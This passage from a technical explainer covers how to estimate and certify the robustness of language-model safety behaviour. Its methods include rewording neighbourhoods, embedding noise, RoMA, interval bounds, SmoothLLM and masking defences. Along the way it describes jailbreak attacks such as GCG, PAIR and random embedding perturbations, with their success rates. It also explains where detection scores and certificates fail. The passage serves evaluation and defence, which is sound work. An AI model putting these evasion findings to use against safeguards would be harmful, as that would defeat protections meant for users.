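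Both forecasts assume that new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's responses breaks that assumption, and ordinary users who phrase things differently from the generator might too. The extreme-value method also needs a large sample for each seed. The ten highest scores are the top 1% of 1,000 rewordings but the top 40% of 25, which is far too much of the distribution to count as its tail.

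### How the generator biases the sample

A language model asked to reword unsafe prompts may refuse. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3 because it refused less often than comparable models, but it still refused to reword four of their 313 requests, all related to biological security. The study therefore has no results for the neighbourhoods of these four requests, which come from one of the most serious categories. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that chat models often refused even to classify existing toxic text.

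It is easier to notice when a generator refuses than when it complies but softens the blunt requests. Softened requests can bias the failure rate in either direction, as explained earlier. An evaluator should report how many requests the generator refused and have a person read a sample of what it wrote.

Many generators also rarely produce the typing errors, fragments and slang that real users write. If a chatbot fails mainly on such prompts, testing it on thousands of tidy rewordings could give a low estimated failure rate with a narrow confidence interval. The interval covers only the chance of drawing different rewordings from the same generator.

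The simplest check is to use a second generator. If the two generators give different masses, each can be correct for its own neighbourhood, and a sample of real prompts can help show which neighbourhood is closer to what users write.

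## Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Text changes only in whole steps, so no word lies a tenth of the way from "ending" to "chapter". This makes it hard to measure how far a failure region extends or how much of its surroundings it fills. Evaluators who want these measurements often change the numbers in the prompt's embeddings instead of its words, because points in embedding space have exact distances between them and regions have volumes. They can also calculate gradients, which show what small change would alter the model's output fastest. However, almost none of the points they test this way correspond to any text.

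### Which numbers to change

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt becomes a single point with 81,920 coordinates. A change to the embeddings passes through the whole model, so it is the closest numerical equivalent to changing the prompt.

Evaluators use sentence embeddings to filter rewordings by similarity. These embeddings come from a separate model and the chatbot never receives them, so perturbing them can test a classifier that takes sentence embeddings as input, but not the chatbot's responses.

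Internal activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads the prompt. The same token has different activations in different sentences. Changing the activations directly bypasses the earlier layers and can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Distances in these three spaces can't be converted into one another by a fixed rule, so evaluators also have to say which space a radius refers to.

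### Narrow pockets or broad regions

Researchers first argued about the shape of failure regions in image classifiers. An image is already a list of numbers, so they could perturb it directly.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. For one small network that read handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise averaging 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. The researchers concluded that the failures lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that this account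 does not explain how training would create such pockets.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that failures occupy broad regions instead. Much of what a neural network does is add up weighted inputs. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the total, and the weights have average size $m$, the total increases by $\varepsilon m n$. For an image of 784 pixels, that is $784\,\varepsilon m$. If the direction of each shift is random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically changes by only about $28\,\varepsilon m$. Failures are plentiful, because any sufficiently large change in roughly the right direction causes one, but random noise is a poor way to find them.

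When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in such a direction, the wrong label persisted over a long continuous stretch. Broad regions of failure also help explain why different networks often fail on the same images, since small, scattered failures would be unlikely to overlap so often.

An evaluator who already has a failing input can examine the region around it by perturbing that input. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, did this for three classifiers. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier, made 100 copies of each image with random noise added, and checked whether the wrong label remained. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to move every image out of the wrong region. The correctly labelled originals were even more stable. With the largest classifier, the 100 noisy copies of an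 image usually either all kept their label or all lost it, so an average over images would have hidden the difference between these two groups.

Part of this stability comes from the images' high dimensionality. The largest classifier's images had 146,523 numbers each. Noise as large as the original change is spread across all these dimensions, so it moves an image only about 1/383 as far in the direction of that change. An image can therefore easily keep its wrong label under such noise even if the edge of the region is close.

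The same geometry reconciles much of the evidence for pockets with the evidence for broad regions, because a region that random noise rarely hits is not necessarily small. Suppose a model fails on everything beyond a flat boundary that lies five standard deviations of the noise from the seed. The failure region is then half of the space and has no outer limit, yet noise around the seed lands in it about three times in ten million. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) summarised the research in similar terms, describing such regions as continuous but low-probability, and as close to real data but not part of it.

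### From a failure rate to a distance

If the boundary is flat, the failure rate under noise gives the exact distance to the nearest failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relationship to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate, $\mu$ the share of noisy points that fail, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance from the seed to the nearest failure is

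$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The formula works because only movement towards the boundary matters, and noise in any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

| Share of noisy points that fail | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |

The number of dimensions, $n$, does not appear in the formula, but the noise moves the point a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For the 20-token prompt with 81,920 coordinates, that is about 286σ. If 1% of the noisy points fail, the nearest failure is 2.33σ away, more than 100 times closer than a typical noisy point. An evaluator who reports that "1% of points at a distance of 286σ fail" could easily make the seed seem well protected.

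The table also shows that reducing the failure rate under noise from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance to the nearest failure.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the adversarial example they found was about as far away as the formula predicted from the noise level. The search can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

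### Where the flat boundary fails

The formula was least accurate for models trained to resist adversarial examples. For one such model, which classified small colour photographs, the nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted. A similarly trained model for handwritten digits resisted small deliberate changes but labelled only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Language models that refuse harmful requests have also been trained against particular failures, so the formula could easily be less accurate for them too.

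A flat boundary for one type of error also doesn't rule out a different type nearby. Adding noise to a photograph of a panda sometimes produced the label "miniature poodle", and the frequency of that label implied an error of that type at a distance of 0.246. Ford and colleagues found one at 0.189, but they also found an image mislabelled as a species of lemur at 0.024.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) more directly tested the assumption behind the flat picture, that networks are nearly linear in adversarial directions. It counted how often a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line. Directions that led to adversarial examples crossed more pieces than random directions did, so the assumption doesn't hold, although the boundary can still be roughly flat at a larger scale.

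The error can be very large in an extreme case. Suppose a model fails at every point more than 288σ from the 20-token prompt and at no closer point. Noise lengths cluster tightly around 286σ, so about 1% of the noisy points would fail. The formula would then put the nearest failure at 2.33σ, although it is actually at 288σ. Something like this could happen if strong noise breaks the model.

Ford and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't require a flat boundary. If a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy points fail, then at least half of all the noisy points lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a failure. This holds for any model, including the imaginary one above, because it is a mathematical fact about Gaussian noise. However, the guarantee is about the noisy points, and an evaluator usually wants to know about the seed.

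Unlike an image classifier, a language model can give different responses to the same input. So $\mu$ has to be the share of noisy points whose failure probability exceeds the threshold. As with the 200 rewordings of the bookshop question, one response per point isn't enough to measure this. With only one response each, a 1% chance of failure everywhere would look like a boundary at 2.33σ.

### The embedding gap

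Most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in an image classifier's input range is an image, even if it looks like static. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 points in its embedding space that represent tokens. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for cases where an embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together.

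The main example is a chatbot that has to say it isn't human when a user asks. The developer wants proof that a classifier will recognise the question in any wording. The developer draws a region around the embedding of one such question and uses a verifier, a program that analyses a whole region at once, to try to prove that the classifier gives every point inside the same label.

This can fail even if the proof is correct. Casadio and colleagues had a language model reword a message in which the user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One result was a question about whether "you" enjoy having a conversation with someone, not about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

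The region's shape affects how many real sentences it covers. The simplest shape is a ball of fixed radius around each known sentence. Small balls are easy to verify because the classifier's output hardly changes inside them, but they contain few or no other sentences. Larger balls contain more sentences but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between verifiability (the share of regions the verifier can prove) and generalisability (the extent to which the verified regions contain unseen sentences of the right kind).

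They get better results by using rewordings to decide the shape. They embed a sentence together with several altered versions and enclose all the points. The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents, takes too long to calculate in many dimensions, so they use a box. An ordinary box lines up with the coordinate axes, which wastes space. If the points lie along the diagonal of a unit square in a strip 0.1 wide, an ordinary box around them has an area of about 1, while a box rotated to follow the strip has an area of about 0.14. In many dimensions, the waste can be far greater.

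Boxes built from rewordings were easier to verify than balls and covered unseen sentences better. The researchers compared volumes and concluded that the gain came partly from a better size and partly from a more precise shape. Training the classifier on the worst points inside these boxes also made more regions provable than training it on the worst points inside balls or adding reworded examples.

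The experiments used classifiers with about 10,000 parameters that read sentence embeddings, and two datasets, one of 6,800 variations on asking whether a chatbot is a robot and one of 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. They don't show whether a large chatbot would give a safe answer. In tests of large chatbots, an evaluator should embed rewordings that weren't used to draw the region and report how many fall inside it, because a verified region could contain almost no text.

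### Random noise and points that match no text

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026), Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues reported that, with random noise added to the embeddings, each of six small open models gave an unsafe response to every request in a 100-request benchmark. This shows that failing points exist around all of these requests, but not how common they are, because a request counted if any of its repeated attempts succeeded. Without noise, the safest model gave at least one unsafe response over repeated attempts to 8% of the requests, and the least safe model did so for 99%.

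These failures may not correspond to any wording that someone could type. Suppose that every other token's embedding lies at least a distance $D$ from the original token's, and that the noise moves the original embedding by $D$ in a random direction. With 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of $D/64$ in any one direction. To end up closer to another token than to the original, the embedding would have to move at least $D/2$ towards it, or 32 standard deviations. This practically never happens, even with 100,000 other tokens. If an evaluator converted each noisy point back to its nearest text, they would get the seed prompt every time.

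A rewording, by contrast, replaces whole tokens and often changes how many there are. The noisy points and the rewordings therefore form two almost separate neighbourhoods around the same prompt, and a mass measured in one can't be used as an estimate for the other. The same caution applies to Biroli's data from the previous section, since most of those variants were noisy embeddings.

Another risk is that failures at such points come from damaged input. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an image classifier 10,000 images of pure noise, and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. They concluded that models behave sensibly only in a thin layer around their training data. During training, a language model never sees embeddings that lie between tokens, so noise may disrupt refusal along with the model's other behaviour. Evaluators who test with noise should count incoherent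 responses separately and check whether the model can still answer harmless questions.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task in which they knew which images were realistic. When they limited the search for adversarial examples to those images, the number of errors fell by 90%. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes and resembled hard cases that people might also get wrong. If language models behaved the same way, most failures found with noise would have no counterpart in text. But they may not, because the task was far simpler than language. Even a 90% reduction would also leave some failures that users could reach.

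Noise tests are directly relevant to anyone who releases a model's weights, since a person who runs the model can feed it any embeddings. People who use a hosted chatbot can normally send only text, so a failure under noise is a reason to test more rewordings of the same request. The evaluator should count it as a text failure only after finding a text that also makes the model fail.

### Ordinary changes are not centred on the seed

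Noise tests treat the seed as the middle of its neighbourhood. Real changes to a prompt may not surround it evenly, as Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They made random changes that leave the meaning alone, such as different formatting and typing errors, and compared a model's internal outputs before and after. If $M(x)$ is an internal output for the original prompt and $\delta$ is a random change, the average shift is

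$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[M(x+\delta)\right] - M(x)$$

For many outputs this was not zero. Although the altered prompts are centred on the seed, their average output can differ from the seed's output. For example, if a model squares its input and the seed is 0, changes of +1 and −1 cancel out on average, but both give an output of 1 instead of 0.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, using 200 examples per task and 200 altered versions of each. On one task, the changes cut accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of change. They then estimated the average shift for each prompt and subtracted it. For formatting changes, this recovered an average of 20% of the lost accuracy for Llama, 68% for Olmo and 93% for Qwen. The results varied widely between tasks, and accuracy on the unaltered prompts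 usually fell a little. The recovery is good evidence that the shift causes part of the loss in accuracy.

These figures probably overstate the effect on a typical task, because the researchers kept only tasks where the changes had already reduced accuracy. They also measured correct answers, not refusals. If refusals behave similarly, a ball centred on the seed's activations will be in the wrong place, and an evaluator should centre it on the average of the altered prompts instead.

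The shape of the noise matters too. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues found that the internal features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. Noise spread evenly over 4,096 directions would put only about 0.1% of its squared length into any five of them, so almost all of the movement would be in directions in which ordinary prompts for the task hardly vary.

### RoMA: estimating a mass from confidence scores

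Evaluators can also use embeddings to choose changes and still test only real text. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) do this in *Towards Robust LLMs*, which adapts a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to language models used as classifiers. RoMA estimates the chance that a random change to an input will change its label. It works as follows:

1. Generate up to 1,000 altered versions of the input.
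2. Record the classifier's confidence in the runner-up label for each version.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and apply a mathematical transformation if they don't.
4. Use the fitted distribution to calculate how often the runner-up would win.

RoMA's advantage is that it can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose there are two labels, so the runner-up becomes the top label when its confidence passes 0.5. If the runner-up's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, which implies about nine failures in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

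Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the whole input region into pieces and classifies each one. On six small networks, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. On six others, RoMA took less than 16 minutes each, but Exact Count failed to finish within 24 hours, so there was no exact result to check RoMA's estimates against.

The comparison covered networks with failure rates between about 11% and 95%, where counting failures in a sample of 1,000 would also have worked well. It didn't test rare failures, for which the normal distribution is most useful. An error of one percentage point is small when the true rate is 50%, but would make an estimate useless if the true rate were 0.1%.

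For language, the researchers tested two BERT models, each with 110 million parameters, on 1,821 sentences from film reviews. They replaced words with others that had similar embeddings, so every altered sentence was still text. On average, the models kept the correct label for 97.2% and 96.6% of the altered sentences. Some of the labels counted as wrong may have been right, because word embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, and swapping them should change a review's label.

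The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution held for 82% of the sentences with one model and 75% with the other. It failed for typing errors even after the transformation. The researchers could check how much this affected the typing-error estimates because they could test every one-character error. The sampled averages of 94.4% and 93.9% were within 0.2 points of the exact ones. That is reassuring for averages over many sentences, but errors on individual sentences can cancel out in an average, and an evaluator mapping the neighbourhood of one sentence needs an accurate figure for that sentence.

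RoMA can also underestimate the failure rate when the scores pass the normality test. If one altered version in 2,000 lies in a separate pocket where the runner-up wins easily, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of missing the pocket. The sampled scores could then fit a normal distribution perfectly, and in the example above RoMA would report nine failures in 100,000 when the real number is more than 50. The method works worst when failures form an isolated region, the kind an evaluator most wants to find, rather than the far end of a smooth spread of scores. Applying it to a chatbot would also require replacing the classifier's confidence with a continuous score for how close each response came to being unsafe.

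### Whether internal scores can replace sampling

Sampling responses is slow, but a model's activations are available before it generates any text. If a score based on them could predict failures, an evaluator could map a large neighbourhood by running the model on the prompts alone. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether scores that detect harmful requests can also predict failures. Its main score used a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

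The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with added text meant to get past its safeguards. The share that drew a harmful response rose from 5% to 27%. As the requests became more dangerous, the score moved in the wrong direction and separated harmful requests from harmless ones less accurately.

It was even worse at predicting which altered requests would succeed. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here it was 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.34, so the requests that succeeded were usually scored as less harmful than those that failed. When the researchers used the score as a filter that blocked about 5% of harmless requests, it stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded.

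Reversing the score would not reliably fix this. Across 23 combinations of models and attacks, the score was significantly worse than guessing in 12 and never significantly better. In the other 11, including every test of Mistral's own score on Mistral, it did not differ significantly from guessing, so reversing it might not help. The labels came from automated judges, which disagreed about how many attacks succeeded. A second judge confirmed only 14 of the 27 successes, although the score's result was 0.22 with either judge's labels.

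The activations do contain the missing information. When Luo and colleagues trained a new score on the same internal signals, using real outcomes as labels, it reached 0.93 on altered requests not used in training. This is consistent with Biroli, who predicted failure probabilities from a network's state before it responded. The new score fell to 0.88 on a type of added text absent from training, and to 0.73 on a public collection of attacks. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores trained on success labels did worse than guessing on unfamiliar types of attack.

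Training such a score requires sampled responses, so the score reduces the sampling needed but can't replace it. An evaluator could sample responses to a few hundred rewordings, train a score on the outcomes, and use it to choose which of several thousand others to test next. The estimate of the mass should still come from rewordings drawn at random.

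## What a robustness certificate proves about text

Sampling tests some of the prompts in a neighbourhood and leaves the rest unexamined. A certificate would ideally cover them all, by proving that no prompt in the neighbourhood $B(x)$ of a seed $x$ has a failure probability above the threshold:

$$p(x') \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x)$$

For a system that makes a single decision about each prompt, such as whether to refuse it, this claim means that every prompt in $B(x)$ gets the same decision as the seed.

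Checking prompts one at a time works only for very small neighbourhoods. A ten-word question with six options for each word has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. Sending each version to a chatbot once, at ten per second, would take 70 days and produce only one response per version. Longer texts have far more versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that synonyms alone can produce a median of $10^{31}$ versions of a film review, and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Researchers therefore look for ways to bound a model's behaviour on many prompts at once, or settle for a weaker claim.

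### Bounding every synonym at once

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each number inside a network can take over all the allowed versions of a text. They start with the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. This gives a box that contains all the embeddings. The ranges then pass through the network layer by layer. If a layer adds up inputs $z_j$ with weights $a_j$, and each $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the total must lie between

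$$\sum_j \min(a_j \ell_j,\, a_j u_j) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \max(a_j \ell_j,\, a_j u_j)$$

Similar rules cover the network's other operations. If every value in the final range leads to the same label, no combination of synonyms can change that label.

If the final range includes both labels, the method proves nothing, even when no real version of the text changes the label. Suppose three synonyms have the embeddings (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and a classifier adds the two numbers and changes its label when the total falls below 4. All three words score 5, but the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 4 in the second, so the totals range from 3 to 7. The proof fails because the box includes points near the corner (1, 2) that score below 4 but match no word, which is another effect of the embedding gap.

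Networks trained in the usual way tend to give ranges too wide to be useful, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the worst-case bound along with the ordinary error. They also let the network rearrange its word embeddings so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. The table gives accuracy when the researchers chose synonyms to cause mistakes.

| Training method | Film reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another |
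|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| Extra training on altered texts | 35% | 71% |
| Interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

The interval method was only four points better than extra training on altered texts for the short sentences of the second task. Its advantage was much larger on film reviews, which have too many altered versions for any training set to cover.

The proof covers only the listed synonyms. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight per word, taken from an embedding space designed to keep antonyms apart, and removed any that made the sentence unlikely. Their networks were also very small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers. Modern chatbots are far larger than BERT, so interval bounds can't certify them.

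### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier $g$ that adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input many times, runs the original classifier $h$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_\epsilon\left[h(x + \epsilon) = c\right]$$

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label wins a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the runner-up wins $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same label to every input within a distance

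$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With two labels and a share $\mu$ of dissenting votes, this becomes $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The previous section used the same expression for the distance from the seed to a flat boundary of the original classifier $h$. Here it holds for a boundary of any shape, but only for the voting classifier $g$. If 1% of the noisy copies get a different label, $g$ is constant within $2.33\sigma$ of the seed, but $h$ may still have an error right beside it.

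Gaussian noise does not fit text well, because an inserted word shifts every word after it. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) handles this by giving each of four word operations its own kind of noise.

| Operation | Noise used for the votes |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Random synonyms, with the closest ones most likely |
| Reordering words | Random shuffling |
| Inserting words | Gaussian noise on the embeddings |
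| Deleting words | Setting random words' embeddings to zero |

Earlier smoothing methods for text covered only synonym substitutions. Zhang and colleagues reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news articles and on product and film reviews, using BERT and an older type of network. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the voting classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. They did not test paraphrases of whole sentences.

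The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports that SAFER, one of the earlier methods, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on these texts fell from 96% to 82%. SAFER's noise had to connect many unrelated words, which made texts harder to classify.

### SmoothLLM and the majority formula

A chatbot writes text instead of choosing a label, so a voting system needs a judge to turn each response into a vote. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, designed such a system for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. It works as follows:

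1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. Get a response to each copy.
3. Have a judge label each response safe or unsafe.
4. Return one of the responses that agrees with the majority.

If each copy independently has a chance $\alpha$ of drawing a safe response, the chance that the system returns a safe response is

$$\sum_{s \ge N/2} \binom{N}{s}\, \alpha^s (1-\alpha)^{N-s}$$

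Here $s$ is the number of safe copies. With nine copies, at least five must be safe. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the terms for five to nine safe copies are 0.066, 0.176, 0.302, 0.302 and 0.134, which sum to 0.98.

| Chance that one copy is safe | 1 copy | 9 copies | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 27% | 15% |

Adding more noisy copies of a prompt makes the vote more likely to match the usual outcome for a single copy. This makes the system safer if the noise usually breaks the attack, but less safe if the attack usually still succeeds.

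Ties count as safe, so with two copies the system fails only if both do. This helps explain why a single extra query reduced attack success so much in the experiments. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of often meaningless characters to add to a request. Its success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% against the model Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% against Llama 2. With more than six copies, it was below 1% for both.

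The system did less well against PAIR, which writes readable prompts. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4. These models are all out of date, but the results for the two attacks clearly differ because a few typing errors can ruin a string that depends on its exact characters and still leave a readable sentence persuasive.

### What happens when the attack survives the noise

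The majority formula needs a value for $\alpha$. Robey and colleagues calculated one by assuming that an attack string fails if and only if at least $k$ of its characters change, which they called a simplifying assumption. Under this assumption, $\alpha$ is the probability that random changes fall on at least $k$ of the attack string's characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption in November 2025 with attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, built from 500 harmful requests. The success rate did not drop to zero after any particular number of changes. It decayed roughly exponentially towards a floor:

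$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a e^{-bi} + c$$

An exponential curve makes sense if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same chance of hitting one. The table shows the fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 for each of two kinds of noise.

| Characters changed | Scattered changes | One continuous block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
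| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Floor | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give no fitted numbers for PAIR, but they report that attack success generally decayed more slowly than for GCG and towards a higher floor. Ordinary rewordings are readable text, like PAIR prompts, so they should behave more like PAIR than like GCG.

The paper describes the original assumption as overly conservative. For attacks that survive $k$ or more changes, it is too optimistic, because it treats a success rate above zero as zero. The revised certificate allows a share $\varepsilon$ of the copies with at least $k$ changes to succeed anyway. If $X$ is the number of changed characters that fall inside the attack string, this gives

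$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k]$$

For a prompt of $L$ characters, of which $A$ belong to the attack string and $C$ change at random,

$$\Pr[X = j] = \binom{A}{j}\binom{L-A}{C-j} \bigg/ \binom{L}{C}$$

The last revision of Robey and colleagues' paper has $\binom{C}{j}$, in this notation, where the formula above has $\binom{A}{j}$, so anyone calculating a certificate should use the formula above.

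Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a company that wants 95% protection against GCG on Llama 2 and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5%. On the curve for scattered changes, the attack's success rate falls below 5% after six character changes. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy changes 24 characters of the prompt. At least six of those changes fall in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$, the chance that a single copy defeats the attack, is at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, but its formula gives 98.6% protection with three.

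With block changes, the same company could not get this certificate, because bringing the success rate down to 5% would take 28 changed characters and only 24 change.

A larger problem is that the 5% is an average over many attack strings, while the formula needs the figure for one string. As with the 200 rewordings of the bookshop question, the average could be 5% because one string in 20 always survives and the others never do. An attacker would keep the string that always survives, and no number of copies would stop it.

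Even if $\alpha$ is correct, SmoothLLM's certificate gives a probability for one attack prompt and does not cover a whole neighbourhood.

### Hiding tokens at random

To cover a neighbourhood, a certificate has to relate the votes on one prompt to the votes on another. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, found a simple way to do this for images, which was to hide random parts of the image for each vote. If someone alters a few pixels, those pixels are hidden in many of the votes, so those votes can't change. For handwritten digits, half of the images had certificates that covered changes to eight or more pixels.

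Cheng, Yang and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026). For each vote, their system keeps $k$ of the $n$ tokens in the user's message, hides the rest from the model and records whether the model refuses. The hidden tokens keep their places in the sequence, so the system masks tokens instead of deleting them.

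Suppose two prompts differ in $r$ tokens. The chance that a random selection misses all $r$ of them is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When it misses them, the model receives exactly the same input for both prompts. The edits can therefore affect at most a share $1 - \rho$ of the votes. In the worst case all of those votes were safe and become unsafe, so a safe majority is certain to survive only if

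$$\text{safe share} - (1 - \rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For a message of 20 tokens, with five kept for each vote, the requirements are as follows.

| Edited tokens | Chance that a vote misses them all | Safe share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | Above 75.0% |
| 2 | 55.3% | Above 94.7% |
| 3 | 39.9% | Above 110.1%, which is impossible |

Cheng and colleagues derive this rule in their proof, as a margin of more than $2(1-\rho)$ between the safe and unsafe shares. But their theorem and algorithm state the required margin as more than $1 - 2\rho$. With 20 tokens and five kept, the stated rule would certify three edits at a safe share of just over 60%.

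The printed rule is wrong because it can certify a prompt even when editing one token could flip the decision. The edited token appears in 25% of the votes. Suppose 60% of all votes are safe, including every vote that contains the token. If the edit turns those votes unsafe, the safe share falls to 35% and the decision flips. The printed rule would still have certified this prompt, because for one edit it requires a safe share of only 25%, which any majority exceeds.

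The mistake affects the paper's results. The proof's rule allows no certificate when the system keeps half or more of the tokens, because one edited token then appears in at least half the votes. The next table compares the largest radius the proof could allow with the median radius the paper reports. It also gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

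| Share of tokens kept | Largest possible radius | Reported median radius | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

The reported figures don't match the printed rule either. With 70% of the tokens kept, a unanimous vote over the paper's 100,000 samples could certify at most seven edits under that rule, but the paper reports a median of eight in one table and an average of 14 to 15 in another. The text also gives SmoothLLM a certified radius of 2.10 tokens, but the table lists 2.10 as its response time in seconds. The reported radii are therefore not usable.

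The measured attack results don't depend on the certificates and may still be sound. When 70% of the tokens were kept, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Cheng and colleagues had also trained the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text, which raises the safe share.

Even the correct rule has two restrictions. First, the proof covers only substitutions because it compares prompts position by position, although the paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions. Inserting one token at the start of a message moves all the others and can count as an edit at every position. Second, the paper calls its certificate deterministic, but the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the safe share is estimated from random samples. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) explains this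 restriction for the image versions.

Robey and colleagues suggest using paraphrases as the noise instead of changed characters. The majority formula would still work, but a neighbourhood certificate would be much harder to prove, because nobody knows how much a program's paraphrases of one prompt overlap with its paraphrases of another. When the noise hides tokens instead, anyone can calculate exactly how often two prompts produce the same input.

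### Proving a bound on one prompt's failure probability

Other certificates give up the neighbourhood and prove something about the responses to a single prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute a lower and an upper bound on its failure probability. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, so the bounds have no sampling error. BEAVER explores possible responses in order of probability:

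1. Start with an empty response.
2. Take the most probable response not yet dealt with.
3. If it is unfinished, calculate the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, have the judge label it.
4. Repeat until every remaining response is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

At any point, the true failure probability must satisfy

$$\text{total probability of unsafe responses found} \;\le\; p(x) \;\le\; 1 - \text{total probability of safe responses found}$$

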